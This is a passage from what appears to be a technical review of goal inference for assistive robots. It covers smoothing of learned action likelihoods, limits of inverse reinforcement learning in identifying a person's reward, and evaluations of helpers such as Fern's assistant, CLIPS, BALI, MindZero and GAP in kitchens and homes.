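Nobody has to write the goal list by hand if a program can find the goals, as DARKO did by detecting where the person stopped. But even where the table has "No" under features, somebody has to decide what the state includes. If the state doesn't include whether the pill box is open, a policy can't react to an open box.

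IRL can sometimes get its action model from the demonstrations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate it by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. The estimate becomes exact if every action keeps recurring in every state. But in recordings of a real kitchen, many actions never occur. If nobody boils water in a pan, the counts can't show what would happen if someone did.

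The adversarial methods require demonstrations of equal length, so Elhadad and colleagues kept recording for a fixed number of steps instead of stopping when the agent reached its goal.

### Two demonstrations or twenty

Suppose the observer has only two demonstrations of each goal, and the person opened the cupboard first on one of the medicine visits and neither of the tea visits. Raw counts give this action a likelihood of 1/2 under medicine and zero under tea, so the next time the person opens the cupboard first, the inferred probability of medicine is 100%. Two visits are too few to justify ruling out tea.

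Smoothing, with one count added for each of the four available actions, makes the likelihoods less extreme:

- Tea: (0 + 1) / (2 + 4) = 1/6
- Medicine: (1 + 1) / (2 + 4) = 1/3

The probability of medicine is now 67%. With the original 20 demonstrations per goal, the same smoothing gave 81%.

Smoothing mixes the learned model with a uniform one. With n demonstrations and four actions, the smoothed likelihood is

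n / (n + 4) × recorded frequency + 4 / (n + 4) × 1/4

The 1/4 at the end is the probability the all-actions model gives to every action. That model has two thirds of the weight with two demonstrations and one sixth with 20. With no demonstrations, it has all the weight, and the posterior stays at 50%.

The four extra counts don't have to be equal. A modeller who knows which actions serve each goal can divide these counts in the same proportions as the goal-serving model, including the 5% allowance for slips. The learned model then starts from 60% instead of 50%. The table shows the probability of medicine after the person opens the cupboard.

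| Demonstrations per goal | Raw counts | Smoothed towards the all-actions model | Smoothed towards the goal-serving model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Undefined | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 69% |
| 20 | 86% | 81% | 81% |
| 200, with the same frequencies as 20 | 86% | 85% | 85% |

Suppose the person actually opens the cupboard first on 10% of tea visits and 60% of medicine visits, and an observer records two visits of each kind. There is a 68% chance that estimates from the raw counts will assign medicine a probability of 1 when the cupboard is opened first, and a 3% chance that they will assign tea a probability of 1. Either estimate will eventually be wrong, and the log loss will then be infinite.

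Smoothing towards the all-actions model gives a log loss of 0.55 nats on later visits that begin at the cupboard, averaged over the possible contents of the two pairs of recordings. The goal-serving model has a loss of 0.57 without any recordings, so two demonstrations of each goal help prediction about as much here as knowing which actions serve which goal. Smoothing towards the goal-serving model uses both and lowers the loss to 0.51. An observer who knew the true frequencies would have a loss of 0.41.

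A more detailed state makes the shortage of data worse, because it divides the same recordings among more cases. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) modelled nine mice that repeatedly chose between two water spouts. The state consisted of the animal's latest choices and whether each had been rewarded, so including one more trial quadrupled the number of states. With 64 recorded sessions, the model predicted new data best when the state covered three past trials. With longer histories it began to overfit, even though they should have held more information.

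### A planner and a classifier in a real kitchen

*Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) compared methods that use domain knowledge with methods that learn from data, testing them on recordings of people cooking one of five dishes. The best simple classifier was naive Bayes. It learns how often each fact about the kitchen holds under each goal, such as how often people making a sandwich are holding a cucumber, and multiplies these probabilities as if the facts were independent.

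With training sets of three or more recordings, naive Bayes was more accurate than the planner for roughly the first 10% to 20% of the actions. After that, the planner was more accurate. A weighted average of their probabilities, with less weight on naive Bayes as more actions were observed, did about as well as the better of the two throughout. It did substantially better than both for part of the range between 3% and 30% of the actions.

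The planner is slow to recognise some goals because it counts only steps in a plan as evidence. Wilken and colleagues give the example of someone who drinks two beers in front of the television and then gets up. Drinking beer is not a step in reaching the toilet, so the planner rates the toilet and the shower as equally likely until the person has nearly arrived. A classifier can learn the connection from recordings, just as it could learn that this person usually takes the tablet after a meal.

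Both kinds of method were demanding. The action model contained 3,411 actions, and the method of Ramírez and Geffner became less accurate after the first 20% of the sequence because the planning program often couldn't find good plans within its limit of 340 seconds. The planner that did better uses a simpler calculation that starts a new plan from the present state. A recurrent neural network, which learns from data instead, never exceeded 25% accuracy, while guessing among the five dishes would give 20%. Wilken and colleagues also point out that labelling recordings by hand is costly and prone to error.

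### Learning without goal labels

A camera could record hundreds of kitchen visits, but somebody would have to say what each was for. *Multi-intention IRL* learns from unlabelled recordings instead. It assumes that a small number of rewards, called intentions, lie behind the behaviour, and starts with a different random guess for each. It then alternates between two steps:

1. For every recorded action, estimate the probability that the person had each intention.
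2. Refit the reward for each intention to all the actions, weighting each action by its probability from step 1.

Step 1 is Bayes' rule for goals, applied to one action at a time:

P(intention | action, history) ∝ P(intention | history) × P(action | state, intention)

Suppose two intentions are equally likely beforehand, and under the current rewards the probability of opening the cupboard is 50% for the first intention and 20% for the second. The action then counts 71% towards refitting the first intention's reward and 29% towards refitting the second's. The new rewards change the probabilities, and the program repeats the steps until the results settle.

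Methods differ in how they calculate P(intention | history). According to Zhu and colleagues, several earlier methods assign a single intention to each recording, which would suit a kitchen visit with one purpose. Their method allows a switch after any action, and the probability of switching depends only on the current intention. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small recurrent neural network to summarise the history so far, so a switch can become more likely as an animal gets tired or has drunk enough.

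Both groups used recordings of thirsty mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations and one source of water. Zhu and colleagues chose two intentions, one leading to the water and the other back to the entrance, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Sheng and colleagues used three, adding exploration. Their model's log loss on new recordings was 0.87 nats per action with one intention and 0.65 with three, compared with 1.39 for a uniform choice among the four actions. However, their network's input at each step includes the action the mouse took at that step, so the model's scores may overstate how well it predicts an action in advance.

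A better fit also doesn't guarantee a more accurate reward. Sheng and colleagues tested their method in a simulated grid where the true rewards were known, and they claim it recovered the rewards for both of the agent's intentions most accurately. In their results, however, a method with a single reward had a lower error for one intention (2.06 compared with 2.40), while their method had a lower error for the other (5.60 compared with 6.74).

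For a helper, the main difficulty is that the intentions come without names and may not be the goals it needs to infer. In recordings of a robot arm, the method of Sheng and colleagues found four intentions that they could recognise: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. These are steps in a task, not goals like tea or medicine. Predictions kept improving as the number of intentions rose to six, the most they tried, but with five or more the segments became too short to interpret. In the kitchen, a program set to find two intentions might separate hurried mornings from relaxed ones. Someone would still have to inspect and name the groups, though this is less work than labelling every visit.

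Sheng and colleagues' method needs a transition model. It also analyses only completed recordings, so it can't yet follow a person in real time. Zhu and colleagues have a version that works without a transition model.

### What behaviour alone leaves open

More recordings reduce sampling error, but they don't remove the ambiguity that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls degeneracy. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a constant reward fits any behaviour.

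A deeper problem appears once the observer admits that people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward combined with a *planner*, by which they mean any rule that turns a reward into a policy, however badly. They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner connects the two. A person who regularly makes tea might therefore be someone who

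- wants tea and plans sensibly;
- wants nothing in particular and goes through these motions regardless;
- enjoys each separate action and never thinks about the next one;
- wants to avoid tea and always picks the action that serves this wish worst.

All four make exactly the same movements. Most people would dismiss the last three as far-fetched, but Armstrong and Mindermann find that formalising this judgement as a preference for the simplest explanation favours the wrong ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program for the person's policy needs hardly any extra code to become a "wants nothing" explanation. The sensible explanation probably needs more, because it has to describe the person's wishes and their typical mistakes separately. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so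 simplicity doesn't rule out the tea-hater either.

Their argument about simplicity is only partly formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and they acknowledge that the result is false in some languages. They argue that it holds in any reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly. Such an observer can predict every action as well as anyone could and still not know what the person wants. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about their paper, compares this to having two physical theories that always give the same predictions, so it doesn't matter which one is used to make them.

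Goal inference is mostly prediction of this kind. To calculate the probability of "tea", an observer needs to know how the person acts on visits labelled "tea", not whether they enjoy it. Whoever labelled the recordings has already made the common-sense assumption that people who make tea usually want some. The ambiguity returns when the helper uses the learned reward to decide what to do, because it would switch on the kettle under one explanation and hide it under another.

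### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the person's reward or planning that the observer can't infer from behaviour. They find it encouraging that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions.

#### Rationality

The most common assumption is that the person is Boltzmann rational. This excludes the tea-hater, and a constant reward no longer fits all behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses equally good actions with equal probability, so a constant reward predicts the same behaviour as the all-actions model. Under this assumption, if someone tends to choose the kettle over the pill box, their reward isn't constant.

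This still doesn't determine the reward. Cao and colleagues show that, for an agent of this type, any choice of state values has exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. A state's value is how much the agent expects to gain from that state onwards. In a kitchen with 100 states and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers, but the policy supplies only 300, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. The 100 state values are the missing numbers. So the observer can't tell whether someone fills the kettle because they like filling it or because they look forward to the tea.

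The assumed model of behaviour may also be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions under which an inferred reward is robust to errors in that model. It concludes that eliminating either the ambiguity about the reward or the errors in the model will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

#### Varied environments

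An observer can distinguish the two reasons for filling the kettle by watching what the person does when it is unplugged. A person who knows that it won't boil will fill it only if they enjoy doing so. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward, up to an added constant, if the same reward applies in both and the effects of actions differ sufficiently between them. When the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

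Their proof assumes that the agent is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without this assumption, no number of environments is enough to identify its goals. For example, a person who wants nothing could still fill the kettle, whether or not it is plugged in.

#### Choice sets

We can infer what a person wants from their behaviour only by comparing it with what else they could have done. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) calls these alternatives the person's *choice set*. In its example, someone uses a joystick to steer an assistive robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, and spills at least three quarters of the coffee however hard they try.

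For example, suppose the person wants either to keep the coffee in the cup or to spill it, with equal priors. The difference between spilling nothing and spilling everything is worth 1, and β is 5. The person spills three quarters of the coffee.

| What the robot thinks the person could have spilled | Probability that they wanted to keep the coffee |
|---|---|
| Three quarters or all of it (correct) | 78% |
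| None, a quarter, half, three quarters or all | 8% |
| Only three quarters | 50% |

A robot that overestimates the abilities of the person demonstrating a task can, at worst, become confident of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them can, at worst, learn nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey prove this for a perfectly rational person and recommend erring towards underestimation. Their robot compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements.

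People demonstrate what they want, not everything they can do, so waiting for the person to show their whole choice set would take too long. If someone can only tilt the cup or overturn it and prefers tilting, then with β = 5 the chance that they overturn it even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

The list of available actions in a goal-inference model is a choice set. Someone who can't lift a full kettle may boil water for tea in a pan. If the model lists using the kettle as an available action, the pan will count as an inefficient way to make tea, and therefore as evidence against that goal.

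#### Questions to the person

Asking "Tea or medicine?" gives the observer a goal label, which is all it needs to add the visit to its recordings. The answer doesn't explain why the person took a particular route. To learn about the reward, the observer has to ask about a case where the possible explanations predict different choices.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a version of this in which an agent acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever the agent's choice surprises the person, they demonstrate what they would have done. The agent therefore gets new evidence about exactly the tasks where its current estimate fails. But answers and corrections are also behaviour, and the observer has to assume the person gives them sincerely and without mistakes.

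### After a change of layout, goals or person

Different rewards that fit the recordings can lead to very different predictions when something changes. In the two-corridor example, the person took the lit corridor on 44 of 50 trips to room A, and the program estimated that darkness reduces their reward by about 2. Suppose the lit corridor also has pictures on the wall. A reward function in which the person doesn't mind the dark and the pictures add about 2 would fit the recordings equally well.

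Both explanations predict that the person will take the lit corridor on 88% of trips to A, and both give room B a probability of 89% if the person enters the dark corridor. An observer who only wants to infer goals in this building therefore has no reason to choose between them. The choice matters once somebody repairs the light. Entering the repaired corridor gives B a probability of 67% if the person disliked the dark, but still 89% if they liked the pictures or walk that way purely out of habit. The 50 trips don't help the observer decide between these explanations, but a few trips past pictures in a dark corridor somewhere else would.

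Cao and colleagues connect this problem to a 1976 argument by the economist Robert Lucas. People adapt their decisions to their circumstances, so a pattern in past decisions may not hold after a policy changes. Predicting what people will do under the new policy requires knowing what they are trying to achieve.

The table shows what each method needs after a change. "Nothing" means that it still runs, although its predictions may be worse.

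| Method | The kettle has moved | A new goal | A new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over goal-serving actions | Nothing, if the steps are the same | The steps that serve it | Nothing |
| Rational planner | The new map | A description of the goal | Nothing, or a new β |
| Reinforcement learning per goal | Retraining | Training for the goal | Nothing |
| Maximum entropy IRL | The new map, if the features capture the person's reasons | A description, if goals share weights | Demonstrations, to refit the weights |
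| Behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation | New demonstrations, unless a learned reward transfers | Demonstrations of the goal | New demonstrations |
| Direct classifier | New labelled recordings, if its inputs depend on the layout | Labelled recordings of the goal | New labelled recordings, if habits differ |

A new goal can also weaken inferences about the old ones. When the only candidates are tea and medicine, filling the kettle is strong evidence for tea. If the person starts making cocoa as often as tea, and is equally likely to fill the kettle first for either drink, then seeing them fill it can't raise the probability of tea above 50%. The model of how they make tea is as accurate as before, but filling the kettle doesn't distinguish tea from cocoa.

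Elhadad and colleagues' definition of *general dynamic goal recognition* includes separate steps for adapting to a new environment and to new goals, but none for adapting to a new person, whose preferences, abilities and habits may all be different.

A simple way to start with a new person is to smooth using counts in the proportions found among other people, instead of equal counts. Suppose others open the cupboard first on 30% of tea visits and 50% of medicine visits. Before the newcomer has given any demonstrations, the probability that a visit is for medicine if they open the cupboard first is 63%. Suppose they then make two visits of each kind, opening the cupboard first on neither tea visit and on one medicine visit. With four counts added for each kind of visit in these proportions, the probability rises to 71%. The newcomer's own habits gradually replace the average as recordings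 accumulate, provided that somebody keeps labelling them.

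## Goal inference in assistive robots and household helpers

Suppose a person opens the cupboard, and the robot's model gives a 60% probability that they want medicine. The robot could switch on the kettle, bring the pill box, clear space on the worktop or do nothing. To choose well, it needs an estimate of how much each action would help or hinder the person under each possible goal.

### Weighing help by the goal posterior

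Fern and colleagues describe this choice as a *hidden-goal Markov decision process*. The person picks a goal from a finite list, then takes turns acting with the helper. The helper doesn't know the goal but shares the person's rewards, and it can normally choose to do nothing.

If the helper knew the goal, this would be an ordinary planning problem. A planner can therefore calculate Q_g(s, a), the value of helping with action a in state s if the goal is g. The helper then averages over the goals:

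value of action a = the sum of P(g | actions so far) × Q_g(s, a) over all goals g

In the kitchen, the values could be minutes that the robot saves the person, with negative numbers for minutes it wastes.

| Robot's action | Goal is tea | Goal is medicine | Average at 60% medicine | Average at 86% medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on the kettle | +2 | −3 | −1.0 | −2.3 |
| Bring the pill box | −3 | +2 | 0 | +1.3 |
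| Clear the worktop | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot should clear the worktop when the probability that the person wants the pill box is 60%, and bring the pill box when it is 86%. A robot that acted on the most probable goal would bring the pill box even at 51%, and would waste almost half a minute per visit on average.

Averaging protects the person only if the probabilities are right. Suppose the model assigns an 86% probability to medicine on a group of visits, but only half of them are for medicine. The robot then brings the pill box every time and wastes half a minute per visit. Doing nothing would have been better, and so would using a uniform posterior, which would have led the robot to clear the worktop.

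The formula also assumes that the robot will know the goal after its next action, so it assigns no value to actions for revealing more about the goal. Fern and colleagues expect this to do little harm when people's first actions make their goal clear.

A stronger result can be proved when unwanted help carries no penalty and the person always accepts useful help. At each turn, the helper offers the action that suits the largest share of the goals still possible. If the person declines, this rules out goals that account for at least half of the remaining prior probability. With eight equally likely goals, the helper can therefore make at most three unwanted offers.

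### Opening doors and fetching ingredients

Fern and colleagues tested their helper on 12 graduate students in two computer games. In one, the students moved through a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold, and had to open a door before each move. The helper could open one door in advance. Opening doors at random would have saved 25% of the students' actions, and an all-knowing helper would have saved 78%. Fern's helper saved 51% or 55%, depending on how it estimated the value of help.

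The helper in this game partly assumed the likelihood and partly learned it. It treated the probabilities from Boltzmann rationality as a number of imaginary observations, then added the students' real choices. This is the smoothing from the previous section, with a rational planner in place of the goal-serving model.

The other game was a kitchen with eight recipes. The helper could open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix and heat, but not pour, because pouring is irreversible. The kitchen had too many states for the helper to update its model after each meal, so the likelihood relied only on the assumption that the students acted rationally. A cautious version, which waited until one recipe was clearly ahead, saved 54% of the students' actions, and a version that acted sooner saved 64%. Fern and colleagues report no results for a random helper in the kitchen, so we can't tell how much of this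 saving came from inferring the recipe.

### Steering a robot arm

A person with a severe motor impairment might use a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a cup. In *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, Jain and Argall used an arm with six degrees of freedom and a joystick with only three axes, so the user had to keep switching between modes that control different movements.

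Their system makes this easier by mixing the user's command with the robot's own:

movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command towards the most probable goal

The robot's share, α, depends on the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable goals. It is zero when the gap is below 30 percentage points and reaches its maximum of 70% above 90 points. If the user wants the cup and the robot is almost certain that they want the bowl, the robot contributes most of the movement and the user has to fight it. Jain and Argall therefore warn that help towards the wrong goal could be worse than no help.

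#### The recursive update

Users can also change their minds, so the system updates its probabilities with

new P(g) ∝ P(observations | g) × the sum of P(g | g′) × old P(g′) over all goals g′

where P(g | g′) is the probability of switching from goal g′ to goal g. Jain and Argall assume a 10% chance of a change at every time step. Suppose the robot is 99% sure of the cup when the user turns towards the bowl, and each new observation favours the bowl by three to one. A model with a fixed goal would need five observations to rate the bowl more probable than the cup. With a 10% chance of a change, two are enough.

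The full system infers the user's goal from two kinds of observation. The first is the distance from the robot's hand to each object, and the system treats nearer objects as more likely goals. The second is the joystick command, which the system assumes to be Boltzmann rational, so a command is more likely under a goal if it points roughly in the direction the robot would choose for that goal.

Jain and Argall chose the rationality parameter β by minimising log loss on recordings from a pilot experiment, and used the same value, 0.045, for every participant. They planned to tune it to each user in future work. This could matter a great deal, since impairments and interfaces affect how precisely people can steer.

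The distance is weaker evidence than the formula implies. The formula counts it again at every time step, so if the arm pauses near the cup, the estimated probability that the user wants the cup rises even though the user has done nothing new. The assumed chance that the user changes goals limits this build-up.

#### What the participants did

The participants were 12 able-bodied people who had never operated a robot arm. They first watched the arm repeat 30 movements that an expert had recorded, and said which object it was heading for. Each scene had only two to four objects, but people were often unsure. The full system was both confident and correct more of the time than they were.

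The participants then steered the arm themselves in three fetching tasks and one task of pouring and placing. Jain and Argall compared their system with two older methods:

- The *amnesic* method considers only how close the hand is to each object.
- The *memory-based* method compares the distance left to each object with the distance from the starting point. Its formula has the same form as the one for maximum entropy IRL, but distance replaces the learned cost.

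The amnesic method identified the user's goal correctly much less often than the others. The memory-based method was most accurate when users kept the same goal, and the full system was most accurate when they changed it, but neither lead was statistically significant. Log loss separated the methods better. When users changed their goal, the memory-based method gave high probabilities to wrong goals, and its log loss was significantly worse than the full system's.

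With help, the participants finished their tasks significantly faster and switched modes less often. They were also faster with the full system than with a version that used only distance. However, everyone worked without help first, and then apparently used the distance-only version before the full one, so practice could explain part of both improvements. Jain and Argall did not test help based on the memory-based method, so the study doesn't show whether the full system's better log loss leads to better help. It also included nobody with a motor impairment and no interfaces such as sip-and-puff devices, which people control with their breath.

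### Watching and helping in a virtual home

A household helper has to work out which objects someone needs, how many, and where they should go. In the original Watch-And-Help task, the helper first watches a complete demonstration and then helps with the same task in another home. In *Online Watch-And-Help*, it has to infer the goal while the person is working, and it can't see everything in the home at once. If the person is laying a table, for example, the helper can fetch more plates once it has seen where the first ones went.

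The usual score is the *speed-up*, which measures how much faster the person finishes with help than alone. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) included a helper that guesses the goal at random, and it slowed the person down slightly, with a speed-up of −2.2%. In Fern and colleagues' door game, random help saved 25% of actions because opening the wrong door did no harm. In a home, a helper that carries plates to the wrong room can get in the way.

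Guessing at random is also different from having a uniform posterior. A helper that guesses commits to one goal, whereas a helper that represents its uncertainty can wait, or fetch something useful for several goals.

#### How MindZero learns without goal labels

MindZero trains a language model to list several possible goals with a probability for each. Nobody has to label the training recordings. The program instead rewards the model according to how well its list explains what the person did:

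reward = the sum of q(g) × ln[P(actions | g) × P(g)] − the sum of q(g) × ln q(g)

Here q(g) is the probability the model gives to goal g. The first sum favours goals that are plausible and make the observed actions likely. The last term is the entropy of q, which discourages putting all the probability on one goal.

The reward is highest when q equals the posterior from Bayes' rule. In the demonstrations, the person opened the cupboard first on 60% of medicine visits and 10% of tea visits. With equal priors, the posterior probability of medicine after the person opens the cupboard first is 86%. The reward is −1.05 if the model gives medicine that probability, −1.41 if it gives 50%, and −1.20 if it gives 100%.

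The calculation still needs an action likelihood. In a simple grid world, Zhang and colleagues computed it with a planner, which assumes the agent acts rationally. In the virtual home, another language model supplied both the likelihood and the goal prior. Training there therefore brings MindZero closer to that model's estimates of how people behave, whether or not those estimates are right.

#### Speed-ups in simulation and with people

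The table shows the speed-ups in Online Watch-And-Help, in apartments that were not in the training data.

| Source of the goal guesses | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small language model | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% |
| MindZero, trained from Qwen3-4B | 19.1% |

The large models had to answer without extended reasoning to keep up with the person, and more capable models have since appeared. In the grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash produced no speed-up because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked anything up. MindZero achieved a speed-up of 23% or 24.5% there, depending on which model it started from.

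When Zhang and colleagues trained the model to give only one goal instead of several, the speed-up in the home fell from 19.1% to 10.3%. Removing the entropy term lowered it to 5.2%, while removing the goal prior lowered it by only two percentage points. The prior does, however, keep the model from inferring that the person wants every object in the home, which would explain almost anything they picked up.

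Twelve people then did four of the household tasks in the simulator. The speed-up was 2.6% with the untrained small model, 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. The difference between MindZero and Gemini 3 Flash was not statistically significant, but 12 people are too few to show that the two are equally good. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for an all-knowing helper, so it's unclear how much faster the tasks could have been.

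### Combining actions with speech

People often talk while they work, and expect others to use the situation to understand them. Someone who has just put three plates on the table might say "Could you get the forks and knives?" and expect three of each. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents a helper called CLIPS that makes such inferences.

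CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both themselves and the assistant. The person carries out their own part with Boltzmann rationality and sometimes mentions one or more upcoming steps aloud. CLIPS therefore uses a planner to compute the likelihood of an action, and a language model to estimate how probable the person's words are if they want to communicate a particular step. It multiplies the two likelihoods.

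Suppose the demonstrations show that a person is six times as likely to open the cupboard on a medicine visit as on a tea visit. If both visits are equally likely beforehand, seeing the person open the cupboard makes the odds of medicine 6 to 1, or 86%. The person then says "Can you open that for me?", which could refer to the pill box or the tea tin but is twice as likely on a medicine visit. This raises the odds to 12 to 1, or 92%.

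CLIPS leaves its own actions out of the likelihood. If it treated them as part of the person's plan, a robot that had been standing still could infer that the person had a goal they could reach without help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with keys, doors and four gems, and on 25 household problems with 6 to 12 possible goals. The table shows the average probability given to the true goal.

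| Evidence | Puzzles | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and speech (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Speech only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Uniform posterior | 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.17 |

In the puzzles, people gave the true goal a probability of 0.67, and GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, gave it 0.29. When the helper inferred the goal from actions alone, it and the simulated person needed plans 68% longer than with CLIPS.

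These figures probably overstate the value of speech in ordinary situations. The researchers designed the problems to vary how much the actions and the words reveal, and in some the person speaks before doing anything. The simulated person also cooperated with the helper's plan. The results still show that speech and actions can resolve each other's ambiguities when neither is enough alone.

### Goals that nobody has listed

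CLIPS chooses from a list of goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a system that doesn't need one. BALI takes as input a vague preference, such as "I want something sweet and healthy", and the person's first actions. A language model then suggests meals that fit both and scores each one. It also scores how relevant each possible action is to each meal, and the robot searches a few steps ahead for the most relevant sequence. These scores replace the action likelihood, but they aren't guaranteed to behave like probabilities.

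BALI can also ask a question, such as whether the food should be warm or chilled. It chooses the question that should most reduce the entropy of its goal probabilities. It asks only when the entropy exceeds a penalty for interrupting, which is high just after a question and then gradually falls.

In 967 simulated cooking sessions, the person made one of 30 meals that the robot didn't know about in advance. The table shows how often each method's best guess was right, averaged over the session, and how many unnecessary steps the robot took.

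| Method | Correct goal | Unnecessary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 49.8% | 11.8 |
| Small language model alone | 56.4% | 13.1 |
| GOOD, which uses only dialogue | 56.7% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75.2% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, large model | 78.9% | 3.1 |

Without asking questions, BALI was hardly better at guessing the meal than a language model alone, but it took less than half as many unnecessary steps. Most of that reduction must therefore come from how BALI chooses its actions. Asking roughly two questions per session improved its guesses.

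Some of the scores are hard to reconcile. Ghose and colleagues report that when BALI could ask questions, its last wrong guess came within the first 7% of the session. Its guesses should then have been right at least 93% of the time, but the reported scores are 75% and 79%.

Having the recipes still helped a great deal. With the list of 30 meals and many examples of how to make each one, the robot took only 0.12 unnecessary steps per session without questions and none with them. The simulated people made no mistakes, which probably made questions more effective than they would be in a real kitchen. The tests with a real robot consisted of three sessions with members of the research group, and the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation before each step.

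### Given goals and given habits

A robot using BALI asks the person when it is uncertain, but a robot can also steer the person to a Critical Decision Point, where their next action indicates their goal. In a 2026 study, Ghose and colleagues give the example of a table with ingredients for either a salad or a stew. Pouring them into a pan may spoil the salad, so the robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both dishes need. The person then has to choose between the pan for stew and the bowl for salad.

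This robot needs a complete list of goals and a set of ways people pursue each one. It gives every way of reaching a goal the same weight, so its likelihood is close to that of the goal-serving uniform model. It also assumes that the person never changes goals. In the comparison with BALI, an earlier version with the list of 30 meals took 2.1 unnecessary steps per session without using speech. BALI took 1.9 with the same list but no examples of how to make the meals.

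Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, criticise such assumptions. In a real home, somebody would have to list the goals and label past actions with them. A robot that waits until one of many goals becomes probable may have no time left to help. If it treats everyone alike, it can't know to prepare coffee with cream and sugar for the person who drinks it at eight every morning.

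The GAP system learns from records of a household's daily life. A language model identifies and names the goals in these records and assigns actions to them. GAP then learns the likelihood of actions under each goal from observation, by counting how often the person moves from one step to the next and smoothing the counts. Another component predicts which goals will come next and when, so the robot can prepare for a goal before the person has started.

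The table shows what the helpers in this section take as given.

| Helper | Candidate goals | Action likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fern and colleagues | Given | Assumed rational; in the door game, also learned from each user |
| Jain and Argall | Given | Assumed rational, with β fitted to pilot data |
| MindZero | Proposed by the trained model | Assumed rational in the grid; from a language model in the home |
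| CLIPS | Given | Assumed rational for actions; from a language model for speech |
| BALI | Proposed by a language model | Relevance scores from a language model |
| Robot that prompts revealing actions | Given | Equal weight for each listed way of reaching a goal |
| GAP | Extracted from records by a language model | Learned from observation |

Patel and Chernova's criticism of fixed lists applies less to MindZero and BALI, which propose goals themselves. But neither learns a particular household's routines.

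#### When the person reacts to the robot

Patel and Chernova also object to testing proactive robots on fixed recordings, because a recording doesn't include the person's reactions to what the robot does. For example, if the robot moves a cereal bowl to the counter, the person may eat there, carry the bowl to the table or put it back in the cupboard.

They therefore simulated three households, using a language model to determine whether the person accepts, undoes or corrects the robot's actions. They also tried a scripted person who follows the recorded routine as closely as possible. The table shows the *net actions saved*, the number of actions the robot spares the person minus the number the person needs to undo its mistakes, as a share of the actions the person would have taken alone.

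| Helper | Scripted person | Reacting person |
|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| STREAK | 20.3% | −159.9% |
| Language model alone | 19.5% | −174.5% |
| GAP | 30.8% | 17.7% |
| All-knowing helper | 51.3% | 44.4% |

SLaTe-PRO and STREAK are earlier systems that predict the person's next actions without inferring goals. Their F1 scores were 0.63 and 0.68 on fixed recordings, but fell to 0.22 and 0.002 when the person could react. The worst helpers created far more work than they saved, because each mistake led to a situation unlike their training data, where they made further mistakes. GAP avoids repeating a placement the person has just rejected, and learns over time which placements they tend to accept.

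With the reacting person, GAP saved about 40% as many actions as the all-knowing helper. Its help with the current goal was correct more often than its preparation for future goals (precision of 0.62 versus 0.53). Patel and Chernova didn't test a helper that infers goals from a given list, so their experiment doesn't show whether GAP's learned goals work better than such a list. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, simulated the reacting person, and real people may be more or less patient with a robot's mistakes.

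## Goal inference in the care of older people and people with dementia

Researchers who develop care technology model the person receiving care, the caregiver, and the therapist whose methods a robot is meant to copy. A result about one may be of little use for understanding the others. For example, a robot can learn exactly when a therapist would give a hint without learning what the patient wants.

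Most studies observe the person receiving care. *Analyzing Sensor-Based Individual and Population Behavior Patterns via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Cook, 2020) describes how older people move around their homes. *Modeling behavioral deviations in ADLs using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Akbari and Sartipi, 2025) looks for departures from one woman's daily routine. (ADLs are activities of daily living, such as eating and washing.) *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports a care-home test of COACH, an older system that guides people with dementia through washing their hands. *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots* (Zapata, Pérez and colleagues, 2024) presents a robot that accounts for where a person might be walking.

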